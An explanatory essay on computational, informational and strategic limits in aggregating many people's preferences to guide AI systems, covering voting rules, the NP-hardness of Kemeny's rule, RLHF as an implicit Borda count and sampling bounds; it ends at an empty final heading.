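# Whether computational limits constrain AI systems that aggregate the values of millions of people

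## Aggregating many people's values by machine: the steps and the terms

Preference aggregation means combining many people's judgments into one collective result. Elections do this with ballots, and AI companies do it when they train chatbots on the judgments of many people who disagree about what a good answer looks like. Modern social choice theory, which studies how to combine such judgments, dates from the 1950s. A newer branch, computational social choice, studies, among other things, how much computing each method takes. Is computing the result a serious obstacle to using the values of millions of people to guide an AI system?

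Some results in the field suggest that computational limits might constrain these systems, since several well-regarded aggregation methods are provably hard to compute. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and calls the optimisation of humanity's aggregate preferences "computationally intractable", though this covers much more than counting votes, including inferring what everybody prefers and coordinating global production to match. However, election officials count tens of millions of ballots within days, and the simplest methods need little more than addition. Whether computation is a constraint depends largely on the method and on which part of the task is being considered.

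### From inputs to behaviour

Aggregating many people's values by machine takes five steps. The first is to collect the inputs, which means deciding whom to ask and what to show them, such as two chatbot answers or a list of principles. A person whose values go in is a participant (or a voter, if the input is a ballot), and n is the number of participants. The options they choose among are the alternatives, and m is the number of alternatives. In an election the alternatives are candidates, and for an AI system they may be principles or possible responses to a user.

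The inputs then need a form that a program can process, such as a ranking, a set of approvals or a score out of ten. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, say this form should be natural for people to give, informative about their values and usable in training, and they show that a form can easily meet some of these requirements but not others. Comments in an open text box are natural and informative, but the training methods of 2024 could not use them directly. Asking people to sort responses alphabetically would produce usable data that contained no information about their values.

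Next, a procedure called an aggregation rule turns all the participants' inputs into one collective result. When the inputs are ballots, it is called a voting rule.

The result must then change what the model does, and Conitzer and colleagues sketch several designs for this. A jury could rank the candidate responses to each prompt, and a voting rule could merge the jury's rankings before training starts. Alternatively, a program could learn to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, and the developer could combine the predicted ratings of a large simulated sample of the population. The most radical design drops this kind of training. Each time a user types a prompt, the system drafts many responses, simulates the votes of a representative electorate on them, and returns the winner. Because the voting rule runs at every prompt, a delay that would not matter in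 an annual vote could make this system useless.

Last, people check what came out: whether the result follows from the inputs, and whether they can understand why.

The process can run into computational, informational and strategic limits. The computational limit applies to the aggregation rule, when a program would take too long to find the result that the rule defines. (Training a large model is also expensive, but a developer bears most of that expense whether ten people gave input or ten million.) The informational limit arises earlier, in collection and representation, when the inputs lack information that the rule needs. A faster computer cannot supply that information. The strategic limit appears in the inputs but is caused by the rule, because participants give false inputs when they gain by it, and the rule determines which false inputs benefit them. A developer might also have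 to reject a rule that runs in a second if outsiders cannot check its results.

### Five voting rules and one set of ballots

Plurality elects the alternative with the most first-place votes. With m alternatives, the Borda count gives an alternative m − 1 points for each ballot that ranks it first, m − 2 for each that ranks it second, and so on down to zero for last place. The alternative with the highest total wins. Instant-runoff voting removes the alternative with the fewest first-place votes, transfers those ballots to their next remaining choice, and repeats until one alternative has a majority.

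The other two rules start from head-to-head contests. The Schulze method also counts indirect victories. If A beats B and B beats C, A has a chain of victories over C, and the chain is as strong as its weakest victory. An alternative wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking of all the alternatives that has the fewest disagreements with the participants' rankings. It counts one disagreement each time a participant ranks a pair of alternatives in the opposite order.

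Suppose 100 participants rank three alternatives: 40 rank them A, B, C; 35 rank them B, C, A; and 25 rank them C, A, B. For each ordered pair of alternatives, the pairwise matrix records how many participants prefer the first to the second.

| Participants who prefer… | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 65 | 40 |
| B | 35 | – | 75 |
| C | 60 | 25 | – |

A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Every participant has a coherent ranking, yet the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever alternative wins, a majority prefers another.

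Plurality elects A, which has 40 first places. Instant-runoff also elects A. C has the fewest first places and is eliminated, its 25 ballots pass to A, and A beats B by 65 to 35. The Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, elects B. A gets 80 + 25 = 105 points, B gets 70 + 40 = 110, and C gets 50 + 35 = 85. These totals are also the row sums of the matrix, so a Borda count can be computed from the matrix alone. B wins even though 65 of the 100 participants prefer A to B, because only 25 put B last while 35 put A last.

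Schulze's method and Kemeny's rule both choose A, the plurality winner. Schulze's method compares the strongest paths between candidates, where a path is as strong as its weakest link. A's direct path to B has strength 65, and B's only path to A, through C, has strength 60. A's path to C, through B, has strength 65, and C's direct path to A has strength 60. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the ballots. A > B > C has 120, B > C > A has 130, and the other four possible rankings have at least 150.

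The four-to-one split in favor of A is an accident of these ballots and doesn't show that A is the right winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which the Borda count elects C, instant-runoff elects A, and a third method, ranked pairs, elects B. No computer could settle which of the three is right. Somebody has to choose the rule, and that choice is partly a judgment about what a fair compromise is.

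The same 100 ballots also show the informational and strategic limits at small scale. If the organisers had collected only first choices, they would have known that 40 people chose A, 35 chose B and 25 chose C, but they could not have worked out the circle of majorities or the Borda, Schulze or Kemeny winner. Suppose instead that they use the Borda count, and ten of the forty people who rank A, B, C report A, C, B. B falls to 100 points, C rises to 95, and A wins with an unchanged 105, so the ten get their favourite by misreporting their views. The tactic is risky, because if all forty use it, their least favourite option, C, wins with 125 points.

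### What "hard to compute" means

Computer scientists judge a method by how its running time grows with the size of its input. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of the input size. A Borda count reads each ballot once, so doubling the number of participants doubles the work. Once the matrix is ready, finding all the chains for the Schulze method takes a number of steps proportional to m³, so doubling the number of alternatives multiplies the work by eight. This is still manageable for thousands of alternatives.

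The simplest program for Kemeny's rule tries every possible ranking. Three alternatives have 6 rankings. Ten have about 3.6 million, which a computer can check in moments, but twenty have about 2.4 billion billion, which would take about 77 years at a billion rankings a second. Cleverer programs need not try them all, but probably no program for Kemeny's rule can avoid this kind of growth in running time on every input. *Computational Social Choice 2023*, a set of university lectures (Endriss, 2023), lists plurality and Borda among the rules whose winners can be determined in polynomial time, and Kemeny among those for which determining the winner is at least NP-hard.

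NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that fast. Basu and Sabin (2026) use Sudoku as a comparison in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, since filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, which is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone can verify a proposed group by looking up the friendships, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

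A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for all of them. As of December 2026, nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. Whether one exists is the P versus NP problem, and most computer scientists expect that none does. An NP-hard problem need not belong to NP, so its answers may be hard to check as well as hard to find.

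Polynomial time and NP-hardness both describe worst cases as inputs grow. A polynomial-time guarantee covers every input. If P and NP differ, as is usually expected, NP-hardness means only that no program is fast on all inputs. Typical inputs may still be quick to solve, and one cannot infer from NP-hardness how long a particular vote on eight alternatives would take. Endriss warns his students against reading too much into such results, since the cases that come up in practice may be easy. Fortnow takes the same view of hard problems in general. Even if P and NP were proved different, he argues, software could still work well on the problems people care about. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he adds that few real-world problems other than code-breaking still need a general fast method.

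An advance in theory can also fail to help in practice. Fortnow mentions a new algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the minimum time any program needs to solve a famous NP-hard problem in the worst case. He expects the algorithm never to beat the solvers already in use.

### The rule inside RLHF

AI developers have been aggregating people's judgments for years without choosing a voting rule. Their standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, observe that RLHF pools the comparisons of many raters and largely avoids the question of how to reconcile them. The usual interpretation is statistical, according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues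 (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. It treats raters as interchangeable instruments that measure one underlying quality, and their disagreements as noise.

The procedure runs as follows. Raters see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that gives every response y a score r(y), on the assumption that a rater chooses y over y′ with probability

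1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

If two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen, and the larger the gap, the more likely the higher-scoring one is to be chosen. Fitting means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

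*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when raters differ in ways that the data do not record, the fitted scores rank the responses exactly as the Borda count would. The proof rests on an identity that Halpern and colleagues trace to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo: at the best fit, each response's predicted average rate of winning its comparisons equals its actual average rate. The predicted rate rises whenever the response's own score rises, so a response that wins more often on average must have a higher score. A response's average rate of winning is its Borda count on a different scale, so the two rankings are the same.

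Suppose that A, B and C in the example above are three chatbot responses and the 100 participants are raters who see every pair equally often. A wins 52.5% of its comparisons, B 55% and C 42.5%, so the reward model ranks B first. It also predicts that about 52% of raters choose B over A, but only 35% do. Because the model gives each response a single score, it cannot represent a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and its predictions leave the cycle out.

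The theorem assumes idealised conditions: unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real developers have sparse data and a neural network that must generalise to prompts and responses no rater has seen, so RLHF in practice is Borda-like at best. Small changes in the procedure also change the rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce the raters' choices on each pair to a majority verdict and train on that. The implied rule is then Copeland's, which ranks alternatives by how many head-to-head contests they win and gives a three-way tie on the example's ballots.

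*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every training objective of this kind amounts to a collective decision rule, whether or not anyone chose it as one. The rule developers have ended up with is easy to compute, and its known problems are not computational. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to offer less of it. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the information. The pooled comparisons don't record which users were poor or how much the answer mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to sway the model, much as the ten participants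 did when they moved B to the bottom of their ballots.

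## Whether the number of voters or the number of alternatives makes aggregation hard

Most voting rules use the ballots only to compute totals, so a program can read each ballot once, add it to the totals and set it aside. Plurality and the Borda count need one total for each alternative. The Schulze method and Kemeny's rule need the pairwise matrix, which has m(m − 1) entries for m alternatives, however many people vote. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (Dey, 2016) gives methods for finding winners under plurality, Borda and other rules from votes that arrive one at a time. Instant-runoff voting is a partial exception because the program has to return to the ballots after each elimination, but it never needs more than m − 1 passes.

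Filling the matrix is the largest of these jobs. A ballot that ranks m alternatives orders m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so n ballots require about n × m(m − 1)/2 comparisons. For 100 million voters and 10 alternatives, that is 100 million × 45, or 4.5 billion. One core of an ordinary processor can do at least a billion simple operations a second, so it would finish in about five seconds.

With 1,000 alternatives, each ballot contains 499,500 pairwise comparisons, so 100 million ballots contain about 50 trillion. One core would need about 14 hours to process them. A thousand cores could each take 100,000 ballots and finish in under a minute, because the matrices from separate batches can be added together. Hardly anybody could rank 1,000 alternatives, but that is a problem with the inputs, not the computing. Doubling the number of voters doubles the computation and doubling the number of alternatives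 roughly quadruples it, so neither kind of growth is a serious obstacle.

### Kemeny's rule on the 100 ballots

Once the matrix exists, a program for Kemeny's rule never needs the ballots again. In the earlier example, the ranking A > B > C disagrees with 35 of the 100 participants about A and B, with 25 about B and C, and with 60 about A and C, which makes 120 disagreements. The same sum for all six rankings gives:

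| Ranking | A and B | B and C | A and C | Total disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 35 | 25 | 60 | 120 |
| B > C > A | 65 | 25 | 40 | 130 |
| C > A > B | 35 | 75 | 40 | 150 |
| B > A > C | 65 | 25 | 60 | 150 |
| A > C > B | 35 | 75 | 60 | 170 |
| C > B > A | 65 | 75 | 40 | 180 |

Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, sets out an equivalent calculation that shows where the difficulty comes from. Whichever way a ranking orders A and B, at least 35 participants disagree, and over the three pairs every ranking produces at least 35 + 25 + 40 = 100 disagreements. A ranking exceeds this minimum only when it contradicts a majority, and each majority it contradicts adds that majority's margin to the total.

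The margins can be drawn as arrows: one of weight 30 from A to B (65 − 35), one of weight 50 from B to C, and one of weight 20 from C to A. They form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three. Reversing the lightest arrow, from C to A, removes the cycle and gives A > B > C, with 100 + 20 = 120 disagreements. Applying Kemeny's rule therefore means finding the set of arrows with the least total weight whose reversal removes every cycle, which computer scientists call the feedback arc set problem.

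If each participant represented a million people, the weights would be 30, 50 and 20 million, and the search for the best ranking would be the same.

### Growth with the number of alternatives

Three alternatives can form only one cycle. With more alternatives, cycles overlap, and the best way to break one may depend on how the program breaks the others. Trying every ranking is practical for 10 alternatives but infeasible for 20, as the previous section showed.

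A better method builds up from small groups of alternatives. In the example, the best ranking of B and C alone is B > C, with 25 disagreements. Putting A on top adds the 35 participants who prefer B to A and the 60 who prefer C to A, for a total of 120. The best ranking of A and C alone is C > A, with 40 disagreements. Putting B on top adds the 65 who prefer A to B and the 25 who prefer C to B, for a total of 130. With C on top, the total is 150. The lowest total is again 120.

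This works because the number of disagreements with voters that come from putting A on top does not depend on the order of the alternatives below it. The program can therefore store one number for each subset of the alternatives, rather than one for each ordering of that subset. There are 2^m subsets, and each takes at most about m² steps. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (Bredereck, 2009) gives the running time as 2^m × m² × n, but the factor n disappears if the program fills the matrix first. According to *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019), the same approach also works for a generalised Kemeny rule that compares larger sets of alternatives as well as pairs.

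| Alternatives | Comparisons to fill the matrix for 100 million voters | Possible rankings | Steps in the subset method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 billion | 3.6 million | 100,000 |
| 20 | 19 billion | 2.4 × 10^18 | 420 million |
| 30 | 44 billion | 2.7 × 10^32 | 970 billion |
| 50 | 123 billion | 3.0 × 10^64 | 2.8 × 10^18 |

At a billion steps a second, the subset method takes less than half a second for 20 alternatives, about 16 minutes for 30 and about 90 years for 50. Up to about 25 alternatives, a program would spend longer reading the 100 million ballots than finding the Kemeny ranking. More hardware only slightly raises the number of alternatives the method can handle. A thousand cores would cut the 90 years to about a month, if they had enough memory to store a million billion numbers, but would still take more than a century for 60 alternatives.

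In the design that holds a simulated vote each time a user types a prompt, the user has to wait for the result. Once the matrix is ready, Kemeny's rule adds about a tenth of a millisecond if the system drafts 10 responses, but a quarter of an hour if it drafts 30.

In tests on 2009 computers, Bredereck found exact Kemeny rankings for real data with up to about 30 candidates, and the number of votes made no noticeable difference to the running time. One set of tests treated each Formula One race as a ballot that ranked the drivers. The subset method solved almost every season from 1961 to 2008 within a few hours.

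Agreement among the ballots can make the problem much easier than one would expect from the number of alternatives. Bredereck also tested a method that focuses on the alternatives whose order is in dispute. When he merged several search engines' results for the phrase "classical guitar", the subset method took 112 seconds to find the Kemeny ranking, while this method took 0.041 seconds. But it often failed to finish within three hours on the Formula One data, where the order of at least 90% of the pairs of drivers varied between races.

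### Hard elections with three voters

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard under Kemeny's rule to decide whether any ranking has at most a given number of disagreements with the voters' rankings. Deciding whether a particular alternative comes top in a best ranking is probably harder still. Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel showed in 2005 that it is among the hardest problems that a program could solve in polynomial time if it could send one batch of NP questions to a device that answered them instantly.

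The basic hardness proof starts from a set of arrows between alternatives for which it is hard to find the fewest arrows to reverse so that no cycles remain. It then builds an election in which a majority prefers A to B wherever an arrow runs from A to B. McGarvey proved in 1953 that such an election always exists. His construction adds two voters for each arrow. One ranks A, then B, then everything else in some order. The other ranks everything else in the opposite order, then A, then B. The two agree that A is better than B and cancel out on every other pair. The number of voters therefore grows with the number of alternatives, so the proof leaves open whether the problem is still hard with few voters.

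Kemeny's rule is NP-hard even with only four voters, as Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001, so the difficulty does not depend on having many voters. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) give a short version of the argument in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*. The argument represents majority preferences as arrows between alternatives. A fixed number of voters cannot produce every possible pattern of arrows, so the proof converts the pattern into one that four voters can produce. It replaces each arrow from A to B with two arrows, from A to a new alternative E and from E to B. Removing either new arrow breaks the same cycles as removing the original, so removing all cycles from the new pattern is exactly as hard as removing them from the old one.

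Two voters can produce all the first halves at once. One lists A followed by the new alternatives that A beats, then the next original alternative followed by those it beats, and so on. The other lists these groups in reverse order and reverses the new alternatives within each group. The two voters agree only that each original alternative is better than the new ones in its group. Another two voters produce the second halves in the same way.

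An odd number of voters is harder to handle because no pair of alternatives can tie, so every pair must have an arrow. Bachmeier and colleagues proved hardness for seven voters by building on a construction that Conitzer published in 2006. Adding two voters with opposite rankings changes no margin, so the proof also covers every larger odd number. The problem is easy with one or two voters because any voter's own ranking is a best ranking. That left three and five voters, and the case of three stayed open for 25 years.

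AI settled both in July 2026. Peters had been asking language models for a proof for five voters, with little success, until OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra produced one after working on its own for 6 hours and 45 minutes. The model then used that proof and some notes from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a proof for three voters in about four more hours. Peters simplified the argument with help from both models, and he and Claude models formalised it in the proof checker Lean. Madarasi (2026) independently proved the three-voter result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. Kemeny's rule is therefore NP-hard for every fixed number of voters from three upwards.

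The new proof encodes the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each point becomes six blocks of alternatives that have exactly two equally good orders, one for each group. Each link becomes two further alternatives, which cause fewer disagreements when the ends of the link are in different groups, so a best ranking also gives a best division.

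The elections in this proof have very few voters and a vast number of alternatives. For a network of only ten points, three voters would have to rank nearly 900 million alternatives. Peters chose such large blocks to keep the proof simple, and smaller hard elections may exist. But an election with ten alternatives is as easy to solve with three voters as with 100 million.

Madarasi also found that the difficulty disappears if, for every pair, more than two thirds of the voters agree on the order, but that the problem is NP-hard again if the guaranteed agreement is two thirds or less. Above two thirds, the majorities cannot form a cycle. Suppose more than two thirds prefer A to B and more than two thirds prefer B to C. Then more than a third hold both views and so prefer A to C. Fewer than two thirds can therefore prefer C to A, so the majority must favour A. A program can then read the Kemeny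 ranking directly from the matrix. With three voters, a two-to-one split is exactly two thirds, so it falls short of the threshold.

### A fixed list and a growing electorate

If the number of alternatives is fixed and only the number of voters grows, Kemeny's rule runs in polynomial time, because the number of rankings to try is also fixed. Other NP-hard rules also run in polynomial time in this case, including one that Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed in 1876. Dodgson's rule elects the alternative that beats every other head to head, if there is one. Otherwise, it elects the alternative that would need the fewest swaps of neighbouring alternatives on the ballots to beat all the others.

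In the example, A loses to C by 40 to 60 and needs 11 more supporters for a majority. C is directly above A on all 60 ballots that rank C higher, so 11 swaps are enough. B needs 16 swaps to beat A, and C needs 26 to beat B, so A wins with the fewest swaps.

Dodgson's rule needs more than the pairwise matrix, because the number of swaps depends on which alternatives are next to each other on each ballot. To pass a rival several places higher, an alternative must first pass those in between, and those swaps may or may not help it in other contests. *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 1997) proved that finding a Dodgson winner belongs to the same very hard class as finding a Kemeny winner. But with five alternatives there are only 120 possible ballots, so a program can represent an electorate of any size with 120 counts. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick used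 this kind of reduction in 1989 to show that the rule takes polynomial time for any fixed number of alternatives.

A much simpler method usually works when the electorate is large. Homan and Hemaspaandra (2005), in *Guarantees for the Success Frequency of an Algorithm for Finding Dodgson-Election Winners*, analyse a program that considers only swaps between an alternative and the rival directly above it on a ballot. For each rival that beats or ties the alternative, the program calculates how many voters would have to switch for the alternative to win that contest, then counts the ballots on which the rival is directly above it. If there are enough such ballots for every rival, the program adds up the required swaps and labels the answer "definitely"; otherwise, it uses the label "maybe". A "definitely" answer is always correct because each swap changes only one contest, so fewer swaps would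 not be enough.

For voters who rank the alternatives at random, the chance that any alternative gets a "maybe" is below

2(m² − m) × e^(−n / 8m²).

Extra voters make this problem easier because chance leads grow more slowly than the number of voters. With n random voters and m alternatives, a rival's lead is typically around √n votes, but the rival is directly above the alternative on about n/m ballots. Once n is much larger than m², there are nearly always enough of these ballots to close the gap. For 10 alternatives and 10,000 voters, the bound is less than one in a thousand. For 1,000 alternatives and 100 million voters, it is above 1 and so guarantees nothing, but with 200 million voters it falls below one in 30,000.

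But real voters do not rank at random. A rival that most people prefer can have a lead of many millions, and too few ballots may rank it directly above the other alternative.

### Voters who are partly random

Smoothed analysis is a compromise between assuming random inputs and assuming the worst case. An adversary chooses the hardest input it can, which is then changed slightly at random. A program counts as fast if its average running time over these random changes is polynomial for every input the adversary could choose. Spielman and Teng developed the approach and used it to explain why a standard optimisation method is fast in practice even though it is very slow in the worst case.

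Xia and Zheng (2020), in *The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings*, obtained the first such results for finding the winner of a vote. In one of their models, the adversary gives each voter a central ranking, and a ballot becomes less likely with each pair of alternatives it orders differently from that ranking. Kemeny's rule stays hard in this model, because a program that was fast in this sense would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, which few experts think possible.

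Random noise in the votes does not make aggregation easier, because each margin is a sum over voters. The adversary can choose the central rankings so that the expected margins form a hard pattern of arrows. These margins grow in proportion to the number of voters, n, while the noise grows only in proportion to √n, so in a large enough electorate the noise is too small to change the pattern.

Xia and Zheng also found that when ballots are similar, an existing program computes the Kemeny ranking quickly with high probability. Its running time grows roughly as 16^d, where d is the average number of pairs on which two voters disagree. That factor is about a million when d is 5. But two random rankings of ten alternatives disagree on 22.5 pairs on average, so the method is practical only when voters already agree on most pairs.

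Xia and Zheng (2022), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, compared Kemeny's rule with Dodgson's when votes are almost completely random. Each voter submits a ranking chosen by an adversary with probability at most 1/m, where m is the number of alternatives, and otherwise every ranking is equally likely. Kemeny's rule remains hard in this model, but Dodgson's rule becomes easy once the number of voters reaches about m² × (log m)², because a method that looks only at neighbouring rivals then nearly always succeeds.

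That hardness result has little bearing on real electorates, because the proof requires at least on the order of m^13 voters for m alternatives to average out the noise. With six alternatives, m^13 is about 13 billion, more than the number of people alive, yet there are only 720 rankings to try. Aggregation may also be hard for smaller electorates under this model, but the proof does not cover them.

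Dodgson's rule loses its advantage in a second model, where people are sure about their favourites and unsure about the rest. The adversary can then almost fix the top part of each ballot and leave only the lower part to chance. Xia and Zheng proved that Dodgson's rule stays hard in this model, which is arguably closer to how people rank long lists. But the elections in their proof have more alternatives than voters, whereas a national vote on a short list of principles would have millions of voters for each alternative.

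## Sampling, approximation and easier rules

A developer who lacks the computing power to compute a rule exactly for a whole population can ask fewer people, accept an approximate result, or choose a rule that is easier to compute.

### Asking 38,000 people instead of everyone

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a population prefers one chatbot response to another, and asks k people chosen independently and at random. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far chance can mislead. The probability that the share in the sample differs from the share in the population by t or more is at most

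2 × e^(−2kt²).

For an error of one percentage point, t is 0.01. The bound falls to 0.1% when e^(−0.0002k) = 0.0005, which gives k = ln(2,000) / 0.0002, or about 38,000 people.

The formula does not include the size of the population. If 60% of people prefer the first response, a randomly chosen person prefers it with probability 0.6, whether the population is a city or the whole world. Halving the error requires four times as many people, but increasing confidence requires a smaller increase. A sample of about 73,000 people reduces the risk of a larger error from one in a thousand to one in a million.

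If each person ranks all the alternatives, one sample can fill the whole pairwise matrix. The sample has to grow a little as entries are added, because each one is another chance of a large error. Getting every entry within one point, again with a 0.1% risk of missing, requires about 57,000 people for 10 alternatives and about 104,000 for 1,000.

Accurate estimates of vote shares do not guarantee the right winner, because the gap between the leading alternatives may be smaller than the error. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2018), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, studied how many random ballots a program must read for the winner in the sample to match the winner of the full election. That number depends on the margin of victory, the smallest number of ballots whose change would alter the winner. If changing a single ballot could alter the winner, any sample might miss that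 ballot. They therefore assume that the margin is at least a share ε of all ballots and allow a probability δ of naming the wrong winner.

The margin depends on the rule as well as the ballots. In the earlier example with 100 participants, the margin is three ballots under plurality, because B would win by 38 to 37 if three of A's supporters switched to B. Under the Borda count, the margin is two ballots. If a large population voted in the same proportions, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 7,000 random ballots would be enough to identify the plurality winner with a 0.1% risk of error. Identifying the Borda winner with the same risk would take about 28,000.

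The table gives Bhattacharyya and Dey's upper bounds, without constant factors. Maximin elects the alternative whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. Single transferable vote with one winner is instant-runoff voting.

| Rule | Ballots to sample, at most | Growth from 10 to 1,000 alternatives (δ = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | log(1/δ) / ε² | none |
| Borda, maximin | log(m/δ) / ε² | 1.5 times |
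| Copeland | log³(m/δ) / ε² | 3.4 times |
| Single transferable vote | m² × (m + log(1/δ)) / ε² | about 600,000 times |

The number of ballots that must be sampled under plurality does not depend on the number of alternatives, because the shares add up to 100%. Only a few alternatives can have large shares, and small shares have small sampling errors. Under the Borda count, all m alternatives can have substantial scores, so the risk that at least one estimate is badly wrong rises with m. Instant-runoff has a much worse upper bound because an error in one round can change which alternatives remain in the next, so the proof requires accurate first-place counts for every subset of the alternatives. Instant-runoff may need far fewer ballots in practice, since Bhattacharyya and Dey's best lower bound for it is the same as for plurality.

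Sampling loses its advantage in close elections. To distinguish 50.01% from 49.99% with a 0.1% risk of error, the formula gives 380 million ballots, so an organiser with 100 million voters might as well count every ballot. Xia showed in 2012 that when voters choose independently from the same distribution, the margin is very likely to be proportional either to the number of voters, n, or to √n. In the second case ε is about 1/√n, so 1/ε² is about n, and the sample must be about as large as the electorate. An organiser does not know the margin in advance, but Dey also gives methods for estimating it from a sample.

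Sampling makes the computing time independent of the number of voters, which was seldom the difficulty. It does not reduce the number of alternatives, so the search for a Kemeny ranking takes as long as before. With 30 alternatives, the subset method still takes about 16 minutes, whether the matrix came from 38,000 people or 100 million. Sampling mainly saves participants' time. If ranking the alternatives takes each person ten minutes, 100 million people spend about 1,900 years in total, while 38,000 spend less than nine months.

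### Small groups and people who do not answer

A random sample of 38,000 gives one-point accuracy only for the population as a whole. A group that makes up 1% of the population has about 380 members in that sample, and the same formula guarantees shares within the group only to within 10 points. For one-point accuracy, the organiser needs 38,000 members of the group, which requires sampling 3.8 million people from the general population unless the organiser can draw from a list of the group's members.

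The number of participants needed multiplies when groups are defined by several categories at once. Two hundred countries, two sexes and five age bands make 2,000 groups, and sampling 38,000 people from each takes 76 million participants. A developer who wants a chatbot to respond well to each kind of user, such as the low-income students in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, can therefore need almost as many participants as a national election.

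Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that everyone selected answers. Suppose 45% of a population supports a principle, and 10% of its supporters but only 8% of its opponents accept an invitation to vote. Then 50.6% of the answers support it, so a minority looks like a majority. A larger sample does not correct this, because it only brings the estimate closer to 50.6%. Organisers can give more weight to groups that answer less often, but this corrects the error only if the people who answer resemble the rest of their group.

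### Sampling issues as well as people

An AI system has to respond to far more issues than anyone could vote on. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models this by sampling pairs of a person and an issue. More important issues are more likely to be sampled, and each sampled person gives a preference on only one issue. A procedure then uses these preferences to choose an outcome for all the issues at once, including those nobody was asked about. Qiu gives the example of training language models on human comparisons, where the raters are the sampled people and the model's possible behaviours are the outcomes.

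The procedure can generalise from the sample to the population because it may choose only from a limited set of outcomes. For yes-or-no issues, Qiu's version of majority voting picks the allowed outcome that agrees with the most sampled answers. The number of answers it needs is roughly proportional to d/ε², where ε is the error and d is the set's VC dimension, a measure of flexibility from machine learning. The VC dimension is the largest number of issues on which the allowed outcomes include every combination of answers. If the choice is among 16 policy packages, d is at most 4, since five issues have 32 combinations. If every combination of answers to 1,000 issues is allowed, d is 1,000. A more flexible set requires more answers because it is more likely to contain an outcome that fits the sample by luck but suits the population badly.

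With enough answers, the chosen outcome's average agreement with the population is very likely to be within 2ε of the best any allowed outcome could achieve. But this is an average over issues, so the outcome can still be badly wrong on an issue that rarely comes up, even if it matters greatly to the few people it affects. For a large neural network, d may also be too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

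The guarantee covers the number of answers needed but not the time needed to find the best outcome. Qiu also analyses procedures that score each allowed outcome against the sampled rankings. If there is one issue and the score counts the pairs of alternatives on which two rankings agree, the procedure is Kemeny's rule applied to a sample. The number of answers needed then grows only slightly faster than the number of alternatives, but finding the best ranking is still NP-hard.

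Older impossibility results also apply to sampling. Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more alternatives can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Qiu proves a version for samples that applies when each issue has at least three outcomes and every combination is allowed. In that case, no procedure can reliably do all three of the following: respect unanimous preferences, order two outcomes using only people's preferences between them, and settle on an order whenever the population is not evenly split.

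### Whether the people left out have had a say

If an organiser samples 38,000 people from 100 million, about 2,600 people are left out for each person sampled. Those left out could object that the result is not theirs, no matter how accurately it predicts the outcome of a full vote.

One reply is that everyone had the same chance of selection, which societies already accept for juries. Qiu makes this comparison with both juries and legislatures. However, juries get their authority from law, and legislators get theirs from an election in which everyone could vote, while a company's sample has neither source of authority. The reply is stronger if a public body or a prior vote has approved the sampling.

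Accuracy is also a weaker argument for sampling when a group is very small. A random sample of 38,000 from 100 million has about a 68% chance of including nobody from a community of 1,000. Those thousand people would rarely change the winner of a full vote, but they might have raised a problem that no one else had noticed. An open vote would let them take part, but the people who choose to vote may be unrepresentative. Organisers can open the vote to everyone and compare the result with that of a random sample. Computing time is no reason to exclude anyone, since counting the extra ballots takes seconds.

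### Rankings that are almost the best

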